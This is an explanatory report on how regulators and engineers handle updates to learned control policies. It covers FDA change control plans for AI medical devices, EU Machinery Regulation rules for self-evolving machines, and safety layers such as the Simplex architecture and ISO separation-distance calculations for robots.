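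The FDA also expects the assessment to cover the rest of the device, including its hardware and other software. If the manufacturer can't resolve the agency's objections to a plan, it can withdraw the plan, and the FDA may still authorise the device without it. Revising an authorised plan generally requires a new submission, but the FDA then focuses on what has changed and does not intend to re-examine updates already made under the old plan.

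### When an update fails its protocol

The FDA recommends that the protocol commit the manufacturer to recording any test failure it can't resolve and not installing the update. The manufacturer may repeat a test if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan, presumably including a broken test rig. But it makes this judgement itself and keeps the reasons in its own records, so a company under pressure to release could be too quick to blame the rig.

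A manufacturer can abandon a planned change, or ask the FDA to review it in the ordinary way, without deviating from the plan. But releasing a significant change without following the plan's protocol generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", legal terms for a product that may not be sold. The FDA can then seize the device or seek a court order.

### The ventilator example

The FDA's example closest to a control policy is a program that recommends ventilator settings. A clinician enters the settings into the machine, which then pushes air into the patient's lungs. The manufacturer lacked data on patients with a particular condition, so its plan allows it to retrain the program for them later. The plan also allows it to adapt the program to individual sites. The aim is to keep the air delivered per breath and per minute within ±x% in a specified range. The FDA leaves x blank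 because the example is hypothetical, but it wants real plans to give specific figures wherever possible.

In one scenario, the manufacturer retrains the program on data from new patients and compares its recommendations with patient outcomes, including the harm that inaccurate settings can cause. The results meet the limits in the protocol, so the manufacturer needs no new submission. It installs the new version only at the sites concerned and updates the labelling.

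In the other scenario, the manufacturer has to use a different reference standard, the method for deciding what the correct answer was. It then needs a new submission, even though the plan lists this change. Otherwise, a manufacturer could retrain its program and then choose a new definition of "correct" that the program happened to meet.

The program in this example is not a true control policy because a clinician applies the settings. If the ventilator applied them itself, each setting would change the patient's breathing and therefore the next measurement. Stored records show how patients responded to the settings they received, but not how they would have responded to the settings a new version would choose. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider whether tests on stored data are enough. For a ventilator that adjusts itself, they probably would not be, and the protocol would need tests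 on an artificial lung and then on closely supervised patients.

### A real update: Fibresolve version 2

Fibresolve is a diagnostic program and doesn't control a machine, but its update provides an example of a plan's tests with real numbers. It analyses chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. In 2024, the FDA authorised version 1, which used only scans. The maker, IMVARIA, then used its plan to add a second neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. If any of these is missing, the program uses version 1.

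Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same 300 patients in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. Of these patients, 83 had the disease and 217 had other lung diseases. Several of the researchers work for IMVARIA. Sensitivity is the share of the 83 that the program identified, and specificity is the share of the 217 that it correctly classified as not having the disease.

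| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The plan set a non-inferiority margin of −10 percentage points. Version 2 passed because both intervals lie entirely above −10. Both also include zero, so the study does not show that version 2 is better. The two versions disagreed about only ten patients, and the totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. On the thin-slice scans that Fibresolve is intended for, version 2 detected the disease in 23 of the 40 patients who had it, and version 1 detected it in 22.

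The 10-point margin for sensitivity is generous. Version 1 found 41.0% of patients with the disease, so a 10-point loss would mean missing roughly eight of the 34 patients it identified, or about a quarter. If version 2 had found three fewer patients than version 1 instead of three more, with an interval of −9.1 to +1.2 points, it would still have counted as non-inferior.

IMVARIA based the margin on the lower end of version 1's confidence interval, which was 31.0%, exactly 10 points below its measured sensitivity. But the width of that interval reflects how few patients the original study included. A smaller study would have produced a wider interval and so permitted a larger loss of sensitivity. It would make more sense to base the margin on how many additional missed diagnoses doctors and patients would accept in return for the update's benefits.

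The plan also required version 2 to meet the fixed minimums set for the original device, a sensitivity significantly above 30% and a specificity significantly above 80%. The mirror-image version would have found 31 of 83 patients (37.3%), which is probably not significantly above 30% in so small a group. The fixed minimum for sensitivity could therefore have stopped an update that the margin allowed. A plan for a robot could use both kinds of test, limiting how much worse each version may be than the last and setting an absolute limit on, say, stopping distance.

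Because both versions were tested on the same patients, neither could do better merely by getting easier cases, and a modest number of patients gives more information than it would if each version had its own group. But these 300 patients had already been used to validate version 1, and they came from two US centres, with records collected between 2005 and 2018. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is not a new, independent validation. No patient was in both the training and test data, which rules out the crudest form of leakage, but reusing a test set has subtler statistical risks.

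A robot's manufacturer could not copy this comparison exactly. Two versions can read the same scan, but two control policies that start from the same position soon move the arm differently and so receive different camera pictures. The manufacturer would have to run each policy many times from the same set of starting positions and compare the outcomes.

### How many manufacturers use the plans

Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). For 72% of the plans, all four elements they checked for were reported: a list of changes, a protocol, a way of notifying users and an impact assessment. The other plans may still contain the missing elements, because manufacturers can leave trade secrets out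 of public documents, but users and outside researchers can't judge tests that are left out.

Use of these plans may be rising. Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025), in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, counted 15 AI-enabled devices with plans by the end of 2024. If Dabek used the same criteria, about 28 of the 43 devices in that count came in 2025, the first full year after the final guidance. The total would then be low partly because the route was new.

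Cost is another explanation. IMDRF expects a submission with a plan to take longer to prepare and to cost more at first, which can delay the launch. It suggests that manufacturers who are worried about delay file the plan with their first change instead of with the original device, when they will also know more about which changes they need. Selling abroad complicates the decision, since not every country accepts the plans. Australia's regulator, the TGA, has consulted on accepting them.

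Manufacturers may also doubt that the FDA will authorise anything useful. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, observe that a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept. Some manufacturers may not need a plan because they intend no significant changes to their devices. Dabek and colleagues call low use a possible missed opportunity and refer to "unidentified barriers". But they found the route open to manufacturers with differing levels of experience, so inexperience is probably not the main obstacle. The count alone can't show which of the remaining explanations is right. We would also need to know how many manufacturers proposed a plan and withdrew it, and how many devices without one later needed a new submission.

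It is even harder to tell how many devices that act physically on patients, such as insulin pumps, ventilators and surgical robots, have plans. The FDA recommends that a device's public summary describe its plan, so the evidence is scattered across individual summaries. A plan for such a device also doesn't necessarily cover a learned policy. Carvalho and colleagues counted 53 devices of all kinds with plans by the end of 2024, and 38 of them were not AI-enabled.

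Some surgical robots are candidates for such plans. In *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from an American surgeons' society, Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) name several that the FDA has authorised, including Moon Surgical's Maestro, which uses AI to help control the camera in keyhole surgery. They argue that such devices need stricter evidence than diagnostic software. A doctor often has time to question a wrong diagnosis, but if a device guides a surgeon to cut the bile duct, the harm is immediate. Monitoring after release would detect this kind of error only after it had injured someone, so a plan for a surgical robot has to rely more on tests before release.

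### Changes that nobody foresaw

The main objection to the plans is that they cover only changes the manufacturer can anticipate. Freyer and colleagues argue that makers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate changes when they apply. They add that the plans don't suit systems designed to keep learning without a defined end point. A manufacturer may discover its device's most serious weakness only after thousands of patients have used it, and the plan probably won't include the fix.

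One reply is that a manufacturer needs to foresee the kind of change and the right test for it, but not the details. The maker of the surgical robot can predict that packaging will change, even though it can't know what its suppliers will introduce in three years. Its plan can specify how accurately the robot must recognise new packaging, and how much accuracy it may lose on the old, without specifying the new weights. A manufacturer can also propose a revised plan as it learns more, and use the ordinary submission for changes the plan doesn't cover.

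This answers the objection for routine retraining, which probably accounts for most updates to a learned policy. It does not help with urgent repairs to unforeseen faults, or with learning that may change a device's behavior in ways its maker never considered. But in those cases nobody has worked out in advance which test would show that the change is safe, so a plan broad enough to cover them would require the FDA to approve changes without knowing what evidence would support them.

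### The proposal for EU medical device law

The European Union may adopt similar plans. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the Medical Device Regulation that would let a manufacturer submit a change control plan with its application. The manufacturer could then make the planned changes without a new authorisation process. Currently, an update to a device's AI may count as a significant change and require a new conformity assessment. Freyer and colleagues, one of whom works for the device maker Philips, report that the cost and paperwork often lead manufacturers to sell devices whose AI model never changes.

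Article 43(4) of the AI Act exempts planned changes from reassessment under that Act, but it does not remove duties under medical device law, so a planned update could still need reassessment under the latter. The proposal would close much of this gap if both laws ended up accepting the same plans.

The proposal is not yet law. A committee of the European Parliament has produced a draft report with amendments, and both the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must adopt the final text. Freyer and colleagues expect adoption in 2027 or 2028. They want the Commission to add guidance on how to implement the plans, and on the evidence and monitoring required for changes the plans don't cover.

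## European rules for machinery that changes its own behaviour

The EU's Machinery Regulation allows a manufacturer to sell a machine that alters its own behaviour, but the manufacturer must limit what the machine can alter and, in some cases, have an outside body assess it. The regulation has no procedure like the FDA's for authorising a list of future changes. Its rules apply from 20 January 2027. Several of them concern only machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) does not define this term. Update C, which lets each warehouse robot adjust its routes from experience, fits any reading of it. Testing companies disagree about whether a trained network with frozen weights does too.

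### Limits on what the machine may learn

Annex III of the Regulation sets out the health and safety requirements for all machinery. The manufacturer must include in its risk assessment the hazards it can foresee, at the time of sale, from the "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour. It can't list every route that twenty robots will find, but it can assess the worst cases its limits allow, such as a robot moving at full speed with its heaviest load when a person steps out from behind a shelf. If the robot is safe enough in those cases, the manufacturer doesn't have to predict the individual routes.

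To prevent a self-evolving machine from learning to exceed its limits, Annex III requires a control system that keeps it within its "defined task and movement space". The manufacturer defines that space, so the protection depends on how narrow it is. If the space is the whole warehouse, a robot that learns a shortcut through the packing area, where people stand all day, still complies. Excluding the packing area from the space would rule out the shortcut.

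Another rule bars changes to settings or rules that "could lead to hazardous situations". It applies to all machinery and covers changes made by operators or by the machine itself, expressly including those made during the machine's learning phase. The control system has to prevent such changes, so a warning in the manual is not enough. A workable reading is that learning must not weaken any protection the risk assessment relies on. The robot could then choose a different aisle, but it could not shrink the zone in which the scanner stops the arm. A literal reading would forbid almost any learning near people, because any new route past a person could end in a collision if the scanner failed. That can't be the intention, since the same annex provides for machines that learn.

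Annex III also requires that it be possible "at all times" to correct a self-evolving machine to keep it safe, but doesn't explain how. Nobody can delete one unwanted behaviour from the weights, so correcting the machine will usually mean restoring an earlier version or tightening a limit. The manufacturer therefore needs to keep a version it trusts and a way to install it on a machine that has lost its network connection.

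Where relevant, the machine must also communicate to operators what it is going to do and why. A robot can signal a left turn with a light, but explaining why it has learned to use the left-hand aisle more often is much harder, and an explanation that software generates afterwards may not give the real cause.

### What the machine must record

Annex III contains four duties to record or display information about software. Only one of them is specific to self-evolving machines.

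| What the machine must record or show | Which machines | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of safety software uploaded after the machine went on sale or into service, and data about interventions | All | Five years after the upload |
| Data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems | Self-evolving machines designed for varying levels of autonomy | One year after collection |
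| Which installed software the machine needs to operate safely | All | Available at all times, in an easily accessible form |
| Evidence of any intervention in the software, or change to it or its configuration | All | No period given |

The first two records serve only to show that the machine conforms to Annex III, when a national authority makes a reasoned request. Suppose the manufacturer uploads new safety software to a robot on 1 March 2028. The log must show that version until 1 March 2033, but after 1 March 2029 the manufacturer may delete the data on a decision the robot made on the day of the upload. An authority that asked in 2030 could find out which version the robot was running, but perhaps not what the software had decided.

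The five-year log is also poorly suited to machines that learn in service, because it covers uploaded versions and a robot that adjusts its own weights doesn't upload anything. The duty to collect evidence of software changes probably covers learned changes, but it sets no minimum period for keeping that evidence. A careful manufacturer would save each learned version of a safety system and log it as if it were an upload.

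The Commission's guide to the Regulation is unfinished, but one of the chapters already released covers the identification of installed software and the five-year log, according to IBF Solutions. IBF does not list the one-year record among the provisions covered in that chapter.

An authority can also ask for the "source code or programming logic" of safety-related software if it needs this to check compliance. The Regulation defines source code as the installed software in a form that humans can understand. A network's weights don't fit that definition, and the code that runs them reveals little about how the robot will behave. The manufacturer's description of the system, also in the technical file, may therefore be more useful. If sensor data control the safety-related operations of an autonomous machine, this description must cover, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limitations,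 its data, and how the manufacturer developed, tested and validated it.

### When a notified body must assess the machine

A notified body must always assess the products in Annex I, Part A. The list includes vehicle lifts, cartridge-operated fixing tools and two machine-learning entries, one for safety components sold separately and one for systems built into a machine. Both entries cover only systems that have self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning and ensure a safety function. The European Parliament and Council justify the outside assessment in the preamble on the grounds that such systems are data-dependent, opaque, autonomous and connected, which might make harm more likely and more severe.

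Update C would not normally need this assessment. The robot learns its routes, but a conventional laser scanner protects people, so the learned part performs no safety function. The limits in Annex III still apply. If the manufacturer replaced the scanner with cameras and a network that kept learning to recognise people, it would need a notified body to carry out the assessment.

Even then, the notified body would assess only the robot's embedded safety system, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), which the Commission's machinery expert group has endorsed. This keeps the cost down. But whether a person detector is fast enough depends on the arm it is used with, so the notified body will need reliable figures for the arm's speed and braking distance.

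In EU type-examination, the manufacturer submits its technical file and gives the notified body access to a specimen of the machine. The notified body checks whether the design in the file is adequate and whether the specimen matches it. If the manufacturer has followed harmonised standards, European standards that give a presumption of compliance with the law, the notified body tests whether the manufacturer applied them correctly. If not, it tests whether the manufacturer's own solution meets the requirements. It then writes a report and, if satisfied, issues a certificate valid for at most five years.

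The Regulation calls for "appropriate examinations and tests" without giving a number of trials or a permitted error rate, figures that established standards do supply for a welded frame. In April 2026, participants in the European Commission's machinery expert group were still worried that existing standards only partly covered the new AI requirements. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that, until harmonised standards appear, manufacturers must base their risk assessments on current technical standards and, to avoid liability, also consider the state of science and technology. Two notified bodies could therefore reasonably ask for different amounts of evidence about the same network.

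### How an approved type is re-examined after a change

A manufacturer with a certificate must tell the notified body about every change to the approved type that may affect its conformity. The notified body examines the changed design, repeats tests where necessary and, if satisfied, issues an addition to the certificate. The Regulation sets no deadline for this decision except that the review must finish before the certificate expires, so an urgent fix might have to wait behind other reviews.

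This test covers far more updates than the definition of a substantial modification, because it applies whether or not the change calls for a new guard. But it applies only to the design of robots not yet sold, and the substantial modification test still applies to those already in use. Most manufacturers will want the same software on old and new robots, so the notified body will often see an update before either receives it.

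A certificate can also become outdated even if the machine has not been updated. The notified body must follow changes in the state of the art and decide whether they require further investigation. If it finds that a certificate is no longer valid, it withdraws the certificate, and the manufacturer must stop placing that machine on the market. When a certificate expires, the manufacturer can renew it without new tests only if neither the type nor the state of the art has changed, so a company that retrains its safety network every few months will rarely avoid new tests.

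Such a company might instead prefer full quality assurance, in which the notified body approves and monitors the manufacturer's quality system. This could suit frequent updates better, but it would rely much more on the manufacturer's own testing.

Certificates issued under the old Machinery Directive remain valid until they expire. According to the minutes of the Commission's expert group, these certificates don't cover the new requirements, so a manufacturer may need a supplementary certificate that covers only AI safety.

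### What counts as self-evolving

On the narrow reading, a machine is self-evolving only if it can keep learning after it is sold. The TÜV AI.Lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026) takes this view and concludes that the rules miss fully trained systems, the most important kind in practice. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, similarly reads the Regulation's terms as describing autonomy and "self-learning".

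The testing company Intertek (2025) argues for the broad reading, under which most trained models count even if the manufacturer freezes them before sale. It reasons that the risk comes from behaviour that nobody programmed directly, and freezing the weights doesn't remove that risk. One of its examples is a pre-trained network that looks for anomalies in manufacturing equipment. Its weights stay fixed, but it still has to respond to patterns that weren't in its training data.

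The wording favours the narrow reading. A frozen network doesn't evolve by itself, because the manufacturer stopped changing it after training. If every trained model were self-evolving, the annex could have referred simply to machine learning. Recital 55 also states that the rules on outside assessment should not apply to "software incapable of learning or evolving".

But under the same sentence, the excluded software must also be "programmed only to execute certain automated functions". This describes conventional code better than a trained network, so a frozen network arguably meets only half of the exclusion. The reasons in recital 54 also support Intertek, because a frozen network is as opaque and as dependent on its training data as one that is still learning. Intertek cites neither recital.

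Both companies had an interest in their answer. Intertek sells testing and assurance for AI systems, and the broad reading would bring it customers. TÜV AI.Lab gave the narrow reading while arguing that machinery should stay under the AI Act, and that case was stronger if the Machinery Regulation left most AI out. Its reading is therefore less credible than it first looks, even though the TÜV companies that own it also sell such services and would gain customers from the broad reading.

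Courts seem more likely to adopt the narrow reading because it fits the Regulation's wording better. Oddly, that reading would let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by freezing a poorly tested network, while a well-tested network that makes small adjustments in service would need it.

The Commission's guide may settle the question in practice. One of its drafting groups is working on AI-based safety functions, and the expert group made AI a priority in April 2026. But by October the editorial group had not fully approved that draft, according to IBF Solutions. Until it does, a manufacturer with a frozen safety network risks paying for an unnecessary assessment if it follows the broad reading, or selling machines without a legally required certificate if it follows the narrow one.

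### Updates A and B under each reading

If a conventional scanner protects people, the dispute doesn't affect update A (the retrained object recognition) or update B (the faster arm). The learned policy does not ensure a safety function, so neither update requires a notified body under the entries for machine learning.

Suppose instead that the robot has no scanner and a single frozen network uses camera images to recognise both goods and people. The network stops the arm when it detects a person too close, so it now ensures a safety function.

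Under the broad reading, this network needed a certificate before the first robot went on sale. Update A changes weights that the network uses to recognise both packaging and people. The change may affect conformity, so the notified body must approve it before the manufacturer sells robots with the new version. Update B does not change the network, but it increases the arm's stopping distance by at least 22.5 centimetres, so the network has to react to people who are farther away. The manufacturer should report this change too, because the old tests may not have covered that distance.

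Under the narrow reading, the entries for machine learning don't apply to either update, and the manufacturer can generally assess both itself. It should still run the same tests, because the risk to a person in the aisle is the same, but nobody outside the company checks the results before release.

Even under the narrow reading, a manufacturer may still need a notified body. Devices for detecting people, when sold separately, are in Part B of Annex I. Their manufacturers can assess them themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. If no such standard covers a device that uses a frozen neural network, its manufacturer needs a notified body.

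### The Digital Omnibus and the missing requirements

Until 2026, manufacturers expected to apply both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation to the same robot. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. It leaves the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery to the Machinery Regulation. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a note from the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, describes this change as a late amendment that was contentious for a long time.

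Supporters of the change argued that two overlapping laws would regulate the same machine twice. For example, the laws defined a substantial modification differently, so update A could have needed a new assessment under one but not the other. However, the AI Act already allowed companies to combine its risk and quality management with their procedures for other laws, which would have avoided duplicate paperwork but not resolved the conflict between the definitions.

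TÜV AI.Lab opposed taking products out of the AI Act. It examined twelve EU product laws and found AI-specific requirements in only one, the Machinery Regulation. It considered that regulation only a partial substitute for the Act, with little on training data or human oversight. It warned that replacement rules would take five to ten years, if they came at all.

The final deal addresses much of this objection, which TÜV AI.Lab raised in March 2026, before the deal was reached. The deal moved only machinery, and the Commission must now add requirements to Annex III through a delegated act, a law it adopts under powers given to it by the Parliament and the Council. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as data governance, human oversight and accuracy, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must apply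 by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own rules for high-risk AI in products take effect.

KAN's note describes the delegated act as still to come. The Omnibus gives no earlier deadline for its adoption, but the Parliament and the Council each have two months to object, and either can extend this to four. To be sure of meeting the date, the Commission would have to adopt the act by about the start of April 2028, which would leave manufacturers only four months to adapt to the final text. They can prepare with the AI Act's harmonised standards, since a high-risk system that complies with the relevant ones will be presumed to meet the new requirements until machinery has its own standards.

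The objection still partly holds, because the delegated act will add health and safety requirements, whereas the AI Act also protects fundamental rights. The new requirements should cover a robot that stops too late for some workers because its cameras recognise them less reliably than others. But machinery law would probably not cover the robot's software unfairly rating those workers as slow, since nobody would be physically hurt.

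The dispute over frozen networks also affects how much the delegated act will cover, because the act will apply only to high-risk AI. Mahler had already noted that this class is linked to assessment by a notified body. If the narrow reading is right, a frozen network that stops the arm may need no outside assessment, and then the new requirements on data and accuracy would not apply to it either.

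## Limiting a robot with safety functions the learned policy cannot change

Updates to the warehouse robot raised fewer questions under the Machinery Regulation when a conventional scanner protected people than when the learned network did. A manufacturer can apply the same separation to the whole robot. The learned policy generates movement commands, and a safety layer of separately verified hardware or software allows each movement, slows it or stops the machine. A typical layer limits the arm's speed, the force it can apply and the space it can enter.

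The safety argument then has two premises: nobody gets hurt as long as the robot stays within its limits, and the safety layer keeps it within them whatever the policy outputs. Neither premise depends on the policy's weights, so the manufacturer can replace the policy without changing the argument, much as a lorry's speed limiter works regardless of who is driving. The manufacturer still has to test whether the new version does its job, but if it doesn't, the worst result should be that the robot stands still or picks the wrong goods.

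The hard cases are those where a hazard falls outside the limits, or where the layer itself depends on something learned.

### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers developed a design of this kind, called the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. They designed it to test new, complex controllers safely and to update control software while a system was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It combines a complex controller that nobody has fully verified (here, the learned policy), a simple backup controller, and a decision module that chooses between them. Engineers certify the backup and the decision module in advance, as *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains.

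Many times a second, the machine goes through these steps:

1. The policy proposes an action, such as swinging the arm left at 1.2 metres per second.
2. A monitor reads the position and speed of the arm and of anyone nearby, and predicts the situation after the action.
3. A switching rule checks whether the backup controller could still bring the machine to safety from there. If so, the action goes ahead.
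4. If not, the backup controller takes over. On a robot arm it usually brakes. In Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, it performs a fixed roll and pull, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).
5. The policy regains control once its proposals pass the check again or, in stricter designs, once a person resets the machine.

The switching rule has to use the robot's predicted motion, because an arm half a metre from someone's head may already be moving too fast to stop before it hits them.

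The guarantee holds only if the backup and the decision module run correctly in every control cycle, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out. If they share a computer with the policy, an operating system crash disables the protection along with the policy. It is safer to run the backup and decision module on their own hardware and to prevent over-the-air policy updates from changing their settings.

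Some later designs allow a backup controller too complex to verify in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replaced that verification with checks while the machine runs. They proved the method safe and applied it to groups of F-16 aircraft whose neural networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. A manufacturer using this method could retrain even the backup controller, as long as it didn't change the checking software.

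### What the robot standards require

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Part 1 (ISO, 2025) covers the robot itself, with clauses on monitoring its speed, limiting its stopping time and distance, and using software to restrict the space it can move in. Part 2 (ISO, 2025) covers the finished "robot application", which includes the goods the robot handles and its task program. An update that changes what the robot handles therefore changes the application, even if the arm and its limits stay the same. ISO contrasts a hot metal bolt, which is small but harmful, with a box of paper tissues, which is large but harmless.

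Both parts have clauses on setting safety function parameters, and Part 2 also has one on verifying them. Neither has a clause on retraining a learned policy, so someone applying the standard to an update would check whether the update changes a safety function, a safety setting or the application.

ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot that moves around, as ISO notes in a proposal for a further standard. The warehouse robot's manufacturer would need another standard for the wheeled base, such as ISO 3691-4 on driverless industrial trucks.

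ISO 13849-1 covers the reliability of each safety function. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 follows the 2023 version of that standard. ISO 13849-1 has five performance levels, from a (lowest) to e (highest). At level d, the probability of a dangerous failure per hour must be at least 10⁻⁷ but less than 10⁻⁶ (one in a million). A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to protect anyone, as when a scanner no longer triggers a stop. If 1,000 robots each worked 4,000 hours a year, the upper limit would allow almost four such failures a year across the fleet. A failure would injure someone only if a person got in the way before anyone noticed the fault.

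Engineers calculate this rate from component data, how many faults the self-tests detect, and the chance that a single cause disables both duplicate channels. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) give figures for an emergency stop made by Siemens, their employer. The button accounts for about 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, and the safety controller, including its input and output modules, accounts for 5. The limit for level e is 100. The calculation doesn't include the policy, so retraining the policy doesn't change the result. Engineers couldn't rate the policy itself this way, because component data don't predict mistakes that come from its training and from unfamiliar situations.

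SICK, which makes safety sensors, says in *More safety for humans and machines* that the old edition of ISO 10218 often required level d for everything, whereas the new one sets a level for each safety function based on risk. IBF Solutions adds that very weak robots, which the standard calls Class I, usually need only level b.

For AI, the most relevant document is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around a machine that AI controls, as in the safety layer described here, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods and sets no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, is to have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024, and voting on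 a draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project record. Until the requirements are published, manufacturers have more established rules for putting a conventional safety layer around a neural network than for using a network inside that layer.

### Update B and the separation distance

Update B raises the arm's speed from 1.0 to 1.5 metres per second. How far away must a person be for the arm to stop in time? The usual formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a specification on robots that work near people. ISO moved most of its requirements into ISO 10218-2, where Annex L, a mandatory part of the standard, now deals with separation distance. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets out the terms:

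S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here v_h is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed, T_r the time the system takes to react, T_s the time the arm takes to brake, and S_s the distance it covers while braking. C allows for how far a hand can reach into the zone before the sensor detects it, and the two Z terms allow for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

In this example, the person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, faster than in the earlier stopping example. Its brakes are weaker and take 0.3 seconds to stop the arm from the old speed. At constant deceleration, they take 0.45 seconds from the new speed, and S_s is half of v_r × T_s. The allowances total 0.2 metres.

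| Part of the distance | At 1.0 m/s | At 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks while the arm reacts and brakes | 1.6 × 0.40 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.55 = 0.88 m |
| Arm moves before braking starts | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 m |
| Arm moves while braking | 1.0 × 0.3 ÷ 2 = 0.15 m | 1.5 × 0.45 ÷ 2 = 0.34 m |
| Allowances | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| **Total** | **1.09 m** | **1.57 m** |

About half of the extra 48 centimetres comes from the person, who can walk farther while the arm brakes. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), a guide from the German accident insurers, gives the walking speed from ISO 13855, the standard for positioning scanners and light curtains. An allowance of 0.2 metres is optimistic for many sensors. In one of DGUV's examples, the sensor reliably detects only objects at least 7 centimetres across and can miss an arm, so the reaching allowance alone is 0.85 metres. A larger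 allowance would lengthen both totals equally and leave the difference at 48 centimetres.

If the manufacturer originally set the layer for 1.0 metres per second, update B requires a new calculation, new stopping tests and perhaps a second scanner. If it instead set the layer for 1.5 metres per second from the start, with a speed cap at that value, a zone of 1.57 metres and stopping tests at full speed with the heaviest load, then version 1 always ran below the cap. Update B changes only the policy's output, and the technical file already contains the right-hand column of the table, so nothing needs recalculating.

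This approach requires a larger zone from the first day. If the arm can reach 1 metre in every direction, the zone around a parked robot covers 20.7 square metres instead of 13.7, and passers-by will stop it more often. A layer that adjusts the distance to the arm's speed avoids much of this, since it can use 1.09 metres until the arm moves faster. But the layer has to measure that speed itself, because using a speed reported by the policy would make the safety argument depend on the policy again.

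The distances also depend on the machine's condition. In a worked example in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), weaker brakes, less certain sensing and a reaction 60 milliseconds slower together add 0.956 metres to the required distance, 0.70 of it because of the brakes. The manufacturer can therefore skip the recalculation after a policy update but has to measure the stopping distance again as the brakes wear.

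### Experiments with safety filters

Several research groups have put safety layers around large learned policies. Many of them use a safety filter, which changes a dangerous action as little as possible instead of always stopping the robot. A common method uses a control barrier function, h, which is positive while the robot is safe. It might be the gap between the arm and an obstacle. The filter chooses the action closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies

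dh/dt ≥ −αh

so the gap can shrink only at a rate proportional to its size. With α = 10 per second, the arm may approach at 1 metre per second from 10 centimetres away, but at only 0.1 from 1 centimetre.

Such a filter can prevent collisions and still leave the robot failing most of its attempts at a task. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested one on a real arm with an obstacle in its way. Each policy made 20 attempts at putting a sponge into a basket and 20 at closing a drawer. The arm hit the obstacle every time without the filter and never with it. But with the filter on, the policy π0.5 completed only 5% of its attempts at each task, and GR00T N1.5 completed 40%. The filter had pushed the arm into positions that were missing from the training demonstrations, and the policies couldn't recover.

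Huang and colleagues then retrained the policies on demonstrations that took varied routes. With the filter on, 65% to 90% of attempts succeeded without a collision. But the filter was still needed after retraining. When they switched it off for the sponge task, the retrained π0.5 avoided familiar obstacles in only 65% to 80% of attempts and unfamiliar ones in 35% to 50%.

Braking a robot arm along its planned path disturbs the policy less than steering the arm off that path. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety layer that slows or stops the arm but keeps it on the path the policy chose. Before each small step, the layer calculates everywhere the arm and the person could be by the time the arm has stopped. If they could collide, it carries out the last stopping motion that passed the check. Without the layer, the policies completed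 79% of their attempts at tasks such as taking a block from someone's hand, but broke a safety limit in every attempt. With it, they completed 80% and broke no safety limits. On a sorting task, the success rate was 80% with this layer and 43% with a barrier-function filter. However, braking can't take the arm around a stationary obstacle.

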